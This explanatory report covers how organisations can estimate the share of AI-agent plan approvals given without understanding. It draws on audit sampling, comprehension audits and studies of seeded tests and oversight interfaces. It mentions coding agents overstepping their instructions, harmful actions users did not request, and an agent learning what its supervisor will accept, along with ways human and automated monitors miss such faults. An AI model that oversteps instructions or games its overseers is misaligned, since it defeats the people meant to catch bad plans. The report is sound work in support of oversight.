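# How many deep audits it takes to estimate how often people approve plans they do not understand

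## What is being estimated and where the methods come from

In many organisations, a plan goes ahead only after a person approves it. The planner may be a colleague or, increasingly, an AI system. For example, a coding agent, which is a program that uses a language model to carry out software tasks in many steps, can list its planned steps and wait for the user's consent. Approval is meant to stop bad plans, but it does so reliably only if the approver understands what the plan would do.

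The record of an approval does not show whether the approver understood what they approved. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that someone who understands nothing about an AI system's output can satisfy a rule that requires only a yes or a no, but that a one-word approval can also follow real deliberation. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval without comprehension "meaningless" and propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research to find out whether they understood it.

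The quantity to be estimated is the rubber-stamping rate, which is the share of plan approvals in a defined population and period that are uncomprehended. A plan approval is one recorded decision by a person to let a proposed plan go ahead. It is uncomprehended, or a rubber stamp, if the approver gave it without the understanding that a stated standard requires. No log contains this rate. To classify even one approval, someone has to carry out a deep audit, usually by questioning the approver, which may take tens of hours including preparation.

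One invented organisation serves as the example throughout. It has 20 approvers, each of whom approves 50 plans a quarter, for a total of 1,000 approvals. Before looking at any of them, management sets a tolerable rate of 5%, meaning it will accept at most 50 rubber stamps in the 1,000. Those 50 could be scattered among the 20 approvers, or they could all come from one person who never reads a plan. Each audit takes 20 hours, so auditing every approval would take 20,000 hours, which is about forty people working full time for the whole quarter. The organisation can do a few dozen audits at most.

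### Rejections, missed errors and rubber stamps

Organisations often already have figures for two other rates, but neither can substitute for the rubber-stamping rate. The three rates have different denominators, and knowing one is not enough to calculate the others.

| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamping rate | approvals without the required understanding | all plan approvals |
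| Share of bad plans approved | bad plans that approvers let through | all bad plans that reached them |
| Rejection rate | plans that approvers turned down | all plans that reached them |

Rejections are the easiest to count. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts, which are requests to take a single action such as running a command. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible. But at a rejection rate of 39%, the 1,000 approvals in the example would come with about 640 rejections, and these don't show how many of the 1,000 approved plans the approvers understood. People can reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want a shorter one, and may then approve the revision without scrutinising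 it. A low rejection rate is just as ambiguous, because an approver who reads every word of consistently good plans will reject very few.

Measuring the share of bad plans that people approve requires plans already known to be bad. Real ones are scarce, so testers run seeded tests, in which they place a deliberately bad item among real ones and watch whether the approver stops it. In a seeded test commissioned by Anthropic with 1,053 paid participants, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through a coding session, and 143 people (13.6%) blocked it. This measures error capture for single commands. The other 86% is not a rubber-stamping rate, because some participants may have understood the command and let it pass because they were in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Some of the 143 who blocked it may have reacted to one alarming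 word without understanding the rest.

Most rubber stamps do no harm, because most plans are sound. Suppose that 50 of a quarter's 1,000 approvals were rubber stamps and that 2% of all proposed plans were bad. Rubber-stamping would then let through an average of one bad plan a quarter. If the rubber-stamping rate doubled to 10%, that average would rise to two, a difference too small to detect reliably by counting failures.

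Financial auditors deal with the same gap between a failed check and actual damage. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. *AS 2315*, its standard on audit sampling, says auditors should expect departures from a control to be more frequent than the accounting errors they produce. For example, a payment with no evidence of approval may still be proper. Under *AS 2201*, the board's standard on internal control, auditors still judge the severity of a weakness by the errors it could allow, whether or not any have occurred yet.

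With an AI planner, the rubber-stamping rate also matters because the 2% may not stay at 2%. Lumbroso notes that an agent that learns what its supervisor will accept has learned about the supervisor rather than the task. If approvers stop reading the plans, the plans could get worse without any visible change in the approval record.

A low rubber-stamping rate is no guarantee of good decisions, of course. An approver can follow a plan perfectly well and still misjudge it.

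### Not trying, and trying without success

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes two obstacles to reviewing an agent's work. The first is approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. This is the case that the term "rubber stamp" suggests. The second affects people who are trying to review the work. An agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can review them, and users may be unable to find out even something as simple as why it changed course.

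Much real behaviour probably falls in the middle. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combined interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners, people decided on permissions by rules of thumb about scope, risk, familiarity and fit with the task, without fully assessing what the agent was about to do. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), users need "epistemic access" to understand a system adequately. Putting a person in the loop does not by itself provide that access.

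An approval counts as uncomprehended if the approver's grasp of the plan fell short of the standard, whatever the reason, so estimating the rate does not require knowing the cause. A deep audit may not reveal the cause anyway. A person who skimmed the plan and a person who studied it and got lost may give the same wrong answers some weeks later, and the skimmer has an obvious reason to claim to have studied it. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy, since fewer prompts might help tired approvers but would do little for someone who cannot follow the plans at all. The PCAOB likewise expects auditors to consider why a departure from a control happened, including whether it came from misunderstanding or carelessness, as well as to count it.

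### From a sample to an upper bound

Sampling means examining some members of a group, called the population, to draw a conclusion about the whole group. Here the population is the quarter's 1,000 plan approvals, and each approval is one sampling unit. In the simplest design, the auditor draws the sample at random, so that every approval has the same chance of selection and nobody can steer the choice towards easy cases. The conclusion applies only to the items on the list from which the sample was drawn. AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, gives the example of an auditor who picks payment vouchers from a filing cabinet. The auditor's conclusion applies to the vouchers in the cabinet, which may not be all the vouchers the company issued. Similarly, a sample drawn from the approval log does not support conclusions about approvals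 that were never logged.

Suppose the organisation audits 20 approvals at random and none of them fails. The best single guess at the rubber-stamping rate is then zero, but that estimate is unreliable. If 50 of the 1,000 approvals were rubber stamps, a random draw of 20 would miss all of them more than a third of the time. If the true rate were 14%, 20 clean audits would turn up only about one time in twenty, and higher rates would make them rarer still. So the organisation can report an upper bound of about 14% with 95% confidence.

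The upper bound is the highest rubber-stamping rate still compatible with the audit results. The confidence level sets how improbable the results must be under a given rate to rule that rate out. At 95% confidence, the cut-off is a probability of 5%, which accountants call the risk and usually quote instead of the confidence level. Confidence describes how the method performs over repeated use. If the organisation repeated the exercise every quarter, its upper bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of quarters over the long run. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this quarter's rate is below 14%, because that probability would also depend on what the organisation believed before it audited anyone.

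An upper bound of 14% is of little use to an organisation that tolerates 5%. Additional clean audits lower the bound. In an example from PCAOB, an auditor who finds no departures in 60 sampled items can accept that the rate is probably within 5%.

These methods deal with sampling risk, the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. Accountants call everything else that can go wrong nonsampling risk. For example, an auditor might examine a faulty item and miss the fault. Auditing all 1,000 approvals would remove the sampling risk but leave the nonsampling risk unchanged. AICPA holds that no sampling method can measure nonsampling risk, but that proper planning and supervision can make it negligible. That may be fair for invoices, but it seems optimistic for judgments about what somebody understood last month. An upper bound based only on the number of failed audits does not account for nonsampling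 risk.

### Attribute sampling and acceptance sampling

These ideas have a long history in financial auditing. Before the twentieth century, many audits covered every transaction. American companies then grew too large for that, and auditors began to test selected items. According to AICPA, an audit programme in the Federal Reserve Bulletin of 1917 had auditors select "a few book items" of inventory. For decades, auditors relied on personal judgement to decide how many items to test. In 1955 the institute published the sample sizes that several accountants thought necessary for the same case study, and found no clear pattern in them. By then some auditors had started to apply statistical theory, while others doubted that it belonged in auditing. In 1962 an AICPA committee concluded that the profession's standards permitted it.

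The relevant branch is attribute sampling, in which an auditor answers a yes-or-no question about each sampled item to estimate a rate. Auditors use it mostly to test controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors. In one of the AICPA examples, a company requires its staff to stamp each paid invoice "Paid". Each paid invoice without the stamp counts as one deviation, whatever its amount. A rubber-stamping rate is a deviation rate where the question is whether the approver understood the plan.

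The 5% in the running example follows the same tradition. PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less where the auditor plans to rely heavily on a control and will run no other tests of it, and 10% or more where the auditor also has other evidence. No feature of plan approvals requires 5%. An organisation whose plans can do irreversible damage might well want a lower rate, which would take more audits.

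Manufacturers had the more practical problem of deciding whether to ship a batch. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out the theory of acceptance sampling in the late 1920s, and the US military applied it to ammunition in the Second World War. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that sampling was useful because testing every bullet would leave none to ship, while testing none would let any defective ones reach the battlefield. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) recounts that Bell's staff were heavily involved in the wartime sampling plans, which later grew into a general military standard.

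In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws a random sample from a batch, counts the defective items, and accepts or rejects the whole batch by a rule fixed beforehand. NIST stresses that the purpose is to decide about the batch, not to estimate its quality. An organisation with 1,000 plan approvals may want an estimate to track from quarter to quarter, or only a decision on whether this quarter's approvals pass.

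NIST recommends acceptance sampling where full inspection is very expensive, where it takes too long, or where testing destroys the item. The first two reasons apply to deep audits, and the third applies to some extent. Questioning makes the approver go back over the plan, so a second auditor can no longer separate what the approver knew when approving it from what they learned during the first audit.

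### How far the analogy with financial controls goes

Attribute sampling carries over well because a plan approval is a control. It is a prescribed step that a named person performs many times a quarter, and each approval leaves a dated entry that can be sampled. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the auditor must determine whether a control was performed and whether the person performing it had the authority and competence to do so effectively. Checking whether the approver understood the particular plan goes one step beyond checking competence.

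Understanding is harder to audit than a stamp on an invoice, which anyone can check and two auditors will rarely disagree about. The AICPA advises that sampling suits controls that leave a trail of documents, but it allows for exceptions such as toll collection on a bridge, where the auditor can pick days and places in advance and watch. An auditor cannot watch someone understand a plan, and so has to judge understanding from the approver's answers and whatever traces the approver left at the time.

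AICPA also requires a deviation to be a departure from something the company prescribed, which rules out vague definitions such as "lack of effective cancellation of supporting documents". "Did not really understand the plan" would fail for the same reason. Until the organisation has written down what an approver must understand, the rubber-stamping rate has no definite value that a sample could estimate.

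Accounting has a similar problem with management review controls, where a manager looks over an estimate and signs it off. The signature is little evidence of how good the review was. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) lists, among common deficiencies, audit teams that did not evaluate what the reviewer had specifically done to assess the assumptions behind a valuation. PCAOB also ranks inquiry, such as asking the reviewer, as the weakest kind of test and does not accept it alone as sufficient evidence that a control works. Deep audits also depend heavily on questions, though asking someone to explain how a plan would fail is a harder test than asking whether they reviewed it.

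AICPA observes that financial auditors also seldom base a conclusion on a single test, so other evidence may contradict a misleading sample and expose it. An organisation that estimates its rubber-stamping rate may have no evidence except its few dozen deep audits.

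## What a deep audit tests and what counts as failing it

If an organisation's only evidence is a few dozen deep audits, its estimate depends heavily on how auditors reach each verdict. The most detailed procedure so far is the comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 for laboratories that use AI to automate their own research. They compare it to the oral examination in a thesis defence. They designed it for research teams, so it needs some changes to fit plan approvals.

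### One audit from start to finish

The auditors first choose a contribution, which is a meaningful unit of research work that a person or team is accountable for. It might be a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and it can include hundreds of code changes. Before telling the contributors about the choice, the auditors read the specifications, code, results and development history, looking for signs that somebody understood the work while it was going on. They may use AI to navigate the material, but they must understand it well enough to run the meeting themselves.

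At this point the auditors may drop a case, for example because the records already show good comprehension. An organisation that wants to estimate a rate cannot allow this, because the well-documented approvals would disappear from the sample and the rest would look worse than the population. Bodkin and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring auditors to go ahead with every randomly selected audit.

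Next, the auditors notify the part of the organisation responsible for the work, which proposes who will attend the meeting. The auditors compare the names with the contribution history, and can insist that a missing contributor attend or disregard someone who had no role. The meeting must take place before the contributors have time to learn what they did not understand. Under the proposal, each laboratory decides how many days to allow.

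The meeting has a time limit, and the suggested limit is ninety minutes. Contributors explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use software, including AI assistants, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. If an answer rests on something they learned after finishing the work, they are supposed to say so. The auditors repeat answers back to check that they heard correctly, and they make allowance for anxiety, disability and language.

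The auditors also depart from their agenda when an answer sounds thin. A fictional case in the proposal shows why. A team has built a system that tests many versions of a model, ranks them by a single combined score and automatically promotes the best one. The team lead describes the system fluently and gives good reasons for using a single score. An auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early. The lead says the system excludes it. A colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win promotion. Nobody present knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails the audit, even though colleagues had reviewed every code change and the automated tests had passed.

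### Tiers and grades

The auditors require contributors to have a deep understanding of the design, how the software behaves and how they made their decisions. Good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results is enough. The auditors expect only limited understanding of the internal workings of AI models, because the whole industry has trouble explaining why a model behaves as it does.

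A deep audit gives a team one of three grades. A team passes if, for every question, at least one contributor shows understanding at the required depth. It fails if it lacks understanding of an important concept or shows a general pattern of ignorance in an important part of the work, and one critical gap can be enough. A conditional pass covers lesser problems that the team must fix by a deadline, such as a gap in a noncritical component, an accumulation of minor gaps, or knowledge lost when a colleague left.

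A team does not fail a deep audit for poor scientific judgement. In a second fictional case, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, reruns the test and ships the report without finding the cause. Under questioning, the engineer lists three plausible causes, explains the decision to move on, and admits having no good reason for discarding the first result. The auditors criticise the analysis but pass the team because the engineer understands what was done and what remains unknown. An audit of plan approvals must also assess understanding separately from judgement.

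### From a team's work to one person's approval

Suppose an agent proposes to move customer records to a new database. It will copy the records, check that the numbers match, switch the company's software to the new database and delete the old copy. One person approves the plan.

The person who approved a plan has to answer alone, whereas a team passes a comprehension audit if its members can answer all the questions between them. Five researchers who each understand a different fifth of a project can pass together. If one of them approved the whole project but could explain only their own fifth, that approval would be a rubber stamp. Team audits would therefore tend to find fewer failures than audits of individual approvers, even if the auditors were equally strict.

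The tiers also need to cover different things, because at the time of approval there is no finished work to explain. The approver should deeply understand the plan's effects, such as which records will change and what happens if the copying stops halfway. They probably only need to be familiar with the reasons this method is better than the alternatives. They should not have to explain why the language model came up with this plan.

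Timing also matters more for an approval, which happens at one recorded moment, than for a research contribution, which develops over weeks. The auditor's question is more exact, because it concerns what one person understood at, say, 10:40 on a Tuesday. The answer is also harder to recover, because someone who spent six weeks on an experiment will remember it better than someone who read a plan once and approved 49 others in the same quarter.

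To pass the audit in the running example, the organisation could require the approver to say, without help, what the plan will change, which steps cannot be undone, what would happen if a main step failed, and what would have been a reason to refuse. An approver could pass without knowing which program will copy the records, but would fail if they believed that the old copy would remain as a backup, however well they explained the rest.

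### Turning three grades into a yes or a no

Attribute sampling requires every audit to count as a pass or a failure, so how the organisation counts conditional passes can decide the result. Suppose it audits 40 of its 1,000 approvals at random and records 36 passes, three conditional passes and one failure. The sample contains four failures if conditional passes count as failures, but one if they count as passes.

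| How the three conditional passes count | Failed audits | Estimated rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As passes | 1 of 40 | 2.5% | about 11% |
| As failures | 4 of 40 | 10% | about 21% |

The tolerable rate of 5% lies between the two estimates, so the choice of rule determines whether the estimate exceeds it. The organisation has to fix the rule before the first audit, because a manager who has already seen the grades could pick the rule that gives the result they want.

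Treating all conditional passes as failures, or all as passes, misclassifies some of them, because Bodkin and colleagues have auditors weigh the approver's level of understanding against the importance of the work. Two equally confused approvers could get different grades because one plan mattered more. That is reasonable when the grade decides whether a release must wait, but the rubber-stamping rate counts every approval that falls short of the standard, whatever the stakes. It is better to have the auditor answer a separate yes-or-no question: did this approver meet the written standard when approving this plan? An organisation that has only the three grades can count conditional passes as failures, which gives the more cautious bound, and also publish the rate with them counted as passes.

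Under the proposal, if the meeting does not happen in time, the case is marked "Unable to Assess" instead of graded, and the work goes on hold, much as it does after a failure. Leaving these cases out could make the estimate too low, since an approver who expects to fail has a reason to be hard to schedule. Counting them as failures avoids understating the upper bound, although it is unfair to people who missed the meeting because they were ill.

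A team that fails can study the work, satisfy the auditors at a follow-up and have the restrictions lifted. Its first audit should still count as a failure, because the approver learned what the plan does only after approving it.

### Cramming and forgetting

The approver's understanding at the time of approval is what matters, because only that could have stopped a bad plan before it ran. The auditor meets the approver later, when the approver may have learned more about the plan or forgotten parts of it.

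An approver who did not understand a plan when approving it may learn enough afterward to pass the audit, which makes the measured rate of rubber stamps too low. Some approvers cram deliberately, while others learn by watching the plan run. An approver who did understand the plan may forget it and fail, which makes the rate too high. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Suppose that 10 of 100 audited approvals were rubber stamps. If cramming lets four of those pass and forgetting makes four of the other 90 fail, the auditors will report the correct rate of 10% despite eight wrong verdicts. With the same forgetting and no cramming, they would report 14%.

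Short notice makes cramming harder. This probably works better for research contributions than for plans, because nobody can master six weeks of someone else's experiments overnight, but a person can learn a two-page plan in perhaps half an hour. An audit of a short plan may therefore have to start within an hour of the notice.

Short notice does not reduce forgetting, which depends on the time since the approval. If the organisation draws its sample at the end of the quarter, some approvals will be three months old. Drawing about three approvals a week would give the same 40 audits with fresher memories. The auditors' preparation adds to the delay, so more thorough preparation gives approvers more time to forget.

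Records from the time of the approval help with both problems, because neither cramming nor forgetting can alter them. If the approver asked the agent what would happen to the old copy, or changed a step before approving, the log shows that they understood some of the plan at the time. Bodkin and colleagues have auditors read such records during preparation and count the absence of expected documents as evidence against the contributors. Counting missing documents this way suits research, where people are supposed to document their decisions. It would be harsh on people who approve plans, since a careful approver may leave no record except a click.

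The auditor could also ask the approver to explain the plan first from memory and then with the plan on screen. An approver who still cannot explain it with the plan on screen very probably never understood it. One who explains it well from memory either understood it or crammed for the audit. The doubtful cases are approvers who remember little but follow the plan easily when they reread it, and the auditor has to judge them mostly from the records.

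Approvers can also misremember what they checked, so one who says "I looked at the rollback step" may be wrong even if sincere. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots who flew scenarios in which automated equipment could mislead them. When the pilots later described how they had made their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there.

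### Objections, and the lack of a trial

Bodkin and colleagues expect some people to cram, or to have an AI system give them answers. They argue that short notice and an agenda prepared in advance make cramming difficult, that the rules forbid AI-generated answers in the meeting, and that auditors may fail anyone they suspect of cheating. They also want a blameless culture, in which a failed audit never leads to discipline or a worse performance review, so that people have less reason to cheat.

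The last reply is weaker than it looks in the proposal's own setting, because a failure still halts any release that depends on the work, and a team will want to avoid that. An organisation that only wants to know its rubber-stamping rate can go further and promise that no single verdict will have any consequence for the approver or the plan. This would give up the deterrent that the proposal is partly meant to provide, but it should make the verdicts more honest.

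Another objection is that the audits may be superficial because the auditors lack expertise, access or time. The paper proposes qualified auditors, deep access to the organisation, technical support and, again, short notice. These precautions are sensible, but there is no evidence yet that an audit can tell people who understood a plan from people who did not. The paper acknowledges that nobody has real-world experience with comprehension audits and calls its own grading rules immature.

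They propose a pilot at a leading AI laboratory, but concede it could leave the main question open. If the auditors found no gaps, the staff might understand their work well, or the audits might be unable to detect ignorance. To help tell which, the organisation could give a plan to colleagues who had never seen it, allow them the same notice as a real approver, and count how many pass the audit. If many do, the notice is long enough for people to cram.

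### How auditing changes the approvals

Bodkin and colleagues expect the audits to improve understanding simply because people know about them. They rely on a 1996 paper by Mosier, Skitka, Burdick and Heers, which reported that people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more and showed less automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated cues in place of a careful search for information.

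The same team's 1998 results make the effect less certain. The experimenters' attempt to make some pilots more accountable than others had no significant effect on performance. In a later analysis of the same data, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But this may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. An organisation that announces an audit programme is also trying to make people more accountable, and it cannot count on the announcement to make them feel that way.

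There are some reasons to expect more from deep audits. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, predicts that accountability will have its strongest effect when people must explain their reasoning to a competent and legitimate audience, and that the response will be weaker or defensive if they see the audience as punitive. A blameless deep audit by an expert fits the first description quite well. Deep audits would also be hard to ignore, because with 40 random audits a quarter, an approver who gives 50 of the 1,000 approvals has about an 88% chance of facing at least one.

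An announced programme may therefore lower the rate it measures. This is welcome, and the estimate remains correct for the quarter sampled. But the estimate does not describe how people approve plans when nobody audits them, so the organisation cannot apply it to a department without audits or to the period after the programme ends.

The organisation can still measure a baseline, the rate without auditing, if it draws its first sample entirely from approvals made before it announced the audits. The announcement cannot change how carefully people read those plans. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* reports that earlier studies found accountability reduces bias in judgement only if people expect it before they do the task. The organisation can measure this baseline only once, because approvers will talk to each other after the first meeting.

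### Other ways to test understanding

Deep audits are expensive, and several cheaper instruments also claim to test whether people are really overseeing an AI system. They measure different things.

| Instrument | When it happens | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Deep audit | after the approval | whether this approver understood this plan |
| Seeded test | during the approval | whether the approver notices a particular kind of fault |
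| Prediction before approval | just before the approval | whether the approver knows what the agent is about to do |
| Unaided comprehension check | apart from any approval | whether the person is able to understand such work at all |

In a seeded test, the tester has the advantage of knowing the right answer. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements (2025)* discusses such tests as a way to enforce the European Union's AI Act, which requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems can understand those systems' capacities and limits. A regulator could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training, or it could watch overseers at work for a set time and record whether they detect faulty outputs and correctly override them. Watching them is much more informative, but it tests only for the faults that occur during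 that time.

*Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster for the hacker convention DEF CON 34, describes a test in which users, before approving an agent's request, type a plain-language prediction of what the agent will do. The researcher compares the prediction with what the agent does, rather than with the agent's own description. Some requests contain planted misbehaviour, such as a hidden change to a parameter, an omitted side effect or a misleading summary. Sabri also counts how often users flag clean requests, since someone who flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A companion poster by Sabri describes a pilot in high school computer science classes. Neither poster's abstract reports results.

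The approver makes the prediction before approving the plan, so cramming and forgetting cannot affect it. But the prediction is an imperfect measure of whether the approver understood the plan. If the plan is to keep the old database and the agent then deletes it, an approver who understood the plan will predict wrongly. To estimate a rubber-stamping rate, auditors should compare the prediction with what would happen if the agent followed the plan. A prediction can also be shallow, because the approver can copy the plan's summary without knowing what could go wrong. Sabri's prototype of a related "comprehension gate" goes a little deeper by generating questions about what a proposed change does and what the risk is.

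Both methods add work to every approval, which changes the behaviour they measure. Having to write a prediction may make people read the plan, or may just make them write something quickly. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to type in the correct value for each AI error they flagged. There, the extra work fell on people who objected. Predictions are required of people who want to approve, so the effect could well be the opposite, and an organisation would have to try it to find out.

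The unaided comprehension check tests a person's abilities rather than a particular approval. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that there is a minimum level of understanding, the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", below which a person can still approve an AI system's work but can no longer oversee it. To meet the threshold, people must be able to check more than whether an output sounds plausible, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when the work should stop. Strength in one of these abilities does not make up for weakness in another.

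Lin and colleagues want organisations to test this periodically with the AI switched off. Software engineers might diagnose a bug that the tester has inserted, and doctors might review a patient's chart that contains planted errors. The test has to be unaided to show whether people can still reason when the AI is wrong or unavailable. Lin and colleagues argue for the threshold but give no measured value for it, so each organisation would have to set its own pass mark.

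People who are able to understand a plan may not use that ability when they approve it. Lin and colleagues note that someone may defer heavily to an AI system on a given day and still be above the threshold. Such a person would pass the unaided check but could still approve plans without thinking them through. A failed check is more informative. If one of the 20 approvers cannot work out what a database plan would do even with plenty of time, the organisation has reason to doubt every approval that person gave to plans of that kind.

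## Rates of unexamined approval measured so far

An organisation needs a rough idea of its rubber-stamping rate before it decides how many deep audits to pay for. Ten random audits will almost certainly include at least one rubber-stamped approval if the rate is 40%, but will include none about three times in four if it is 3%. No published study appears to have measured the rate for plan approvals by questioning the approvers. The organisation therefore has to guess from related decisions, such as approving single commands, reviewing code, checking an agent's finished work and signing search warrants.

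### One dangerous command per person

The best starting point is Anthropic's seeded test from August 2026, in which 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) blocked the one dangerous command each encountered. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

The standard error of a share p measured on n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it is √(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053), or about 1.06 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11.5% to 15.7%.

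This formula assumes that the results are independent, which is reasonable here because each tester contributed only one. If 20 people had each met about 53 dangerous commands instead, the total would be the same, but the share blocked would mostly reflect their habits, and the interval would have to be much wider. Testing each person once also means nobody could learn from the first dangerous command to watch for the next.

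Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the drop. It is also unclear how far the decline applies to plans, because an approver in the running example gives only 50 approvals in a quarter, less than one per working day.

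The dangerous commands do not seem to have been hard to recognise. Anthropic tested its "auto mode", in which a program reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, on the same commands. The program blocked 937 of the 1,053, including all but six of those that people had blocked, and its performance did not decline over a session. Most of the testers who approved a dangerous command therefore probably either did not read it carefully or did not mind what it did.

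The test environment probably led testers to block a smaller share of commands, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have led them to block more. Testers also judged single commands, whereas someone who approves a plan sees all the steps together, which could make a dangerous step easier to understand or easier to overlook.

Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default, and chose the comparison itself. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but they describe typical users, not careful ones. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious. It reports that the program missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

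Anthropic also used a model to grade sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. So people do approve seriously harmful actions in their own projects, but the 6.3% does not apply to sessions in general because flagged sessions are unusual.

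### Why people reject more plans than prompts

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. They probably rubber-stamp plans less often than prompts, though rejection rates don't measure rubber-stamping directly and can't be used to calculate how much less often. Some of the gap probably arises because plans give users more to object to. A plan involves choices of scope and method, while a command that runs some tests involves hardly any. Users may also reject a plan simply because it is a convenient way to ask for changes. But these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole 13-fold gap. Permission prompts can also arrive by the dozen or by the hundred in a day, so users probably read them less closely than plans.

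Changes in a rejection rate over time are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's earlier article reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its August article reported 97%. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have improved, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. The least patient users may therefore be missing from the approval log, which would make approvers look more careful than users as a whole. The same could happen with plans in any organisation that lets people waive approval.

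### Fewer comments on longer code changes

Open-source projects keep public records of how people review each other's code. A contributor proposes a change as a pull request, and others can comment on particular lines before the project merges it into the code. Bodkin and colleagues counted such comments in 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026. They separately analysed 42 accounts that each merged 300 or more pull requests in a single quarter.

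Excluding those accounts, reviewers wrote about 4.0 comments per thousand lines of reviewed code in early 2024. By June 2026 they wrote 1.8 on pull requests with no detectable AI use (46% of the earlier level) and 1.4 on those with it (36%). Yet the share of pull requests that at least one other person formally reviewed stayed near 80% for those without detectable AI use and was around 70% in most months for those with it, so a project that tracked only whether reviews took place would have seen little change.

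Much of the fall in comments per line comes from the growing size of the changes. Based on Bodkin and colleagues' totals, the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 by June 2026 without detectable AI use, and 770 with it. Comments per pull request fell by roughly a quarter in both groups, from about 1.45 to 1.1. Reviewers may have run out of time or patience, but the extra lines may also have needed fewer comments. For example, the line count includes machine-generated files, which people seldom read closely.

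Most of the drop in review among high-volume accounts reflects which repositories were in the data. Another person had reviewed 20% of the pull requests these accounts merged in June 2026, compared with about half in early 2024. In repositories that were active throughout the study, the share was still 44% in June 2026.

This is indirect evidence about understanding, because a reviewer may fully understand a change and have no comments, or may comment on the spelling without understanding what the code does. The figures suggest that attention per line has fallen, but they cannot show what share of approvals were given without understanding.

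### People who were trying to check

Comment counts also cannot show whether reviewers catch mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its three studies each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could edit its plan before it started. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

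In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge answers that the agent had already produced. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. This is worrying for plan approvals, because a plan describes a process and the approver has no result to compare it with.

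The third study compared the agent's ordinary record of its steps with an improved interface. Twelve new participants each had about five minutes to judge each of eight answers, half of which were wrong. They were right 73% of the time with the ordinary record and 77% with the new interface, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers, or 46%, in both conditions. Their average confidence in these mistakes was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, than with the ordinary record, at 3.6.

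Checking was the participants' only job in these sessions, and several said they would not work that hard in everyday use. An approver with other work would probably miss more. On the other hand, the researchers chose tasks that nobody could verify from a single screenshot, and made half the answers wrong. Like the 86% in Anthropic's trial, the 46% is the share of bad items that people let through, but most plans that reach an approver are sound.

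*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) is closer to plan approval. In that study, 13 people at an industrial research laboratory started from an agent's plans, which could contain errors. They rated their habit of verifying AI output at 5.3 out of 7 on average, and spent 70 to 171 minutes on a tutorial, four tasks and some surveys. People like these, with that much time, probably understand plans better than the typical approver.

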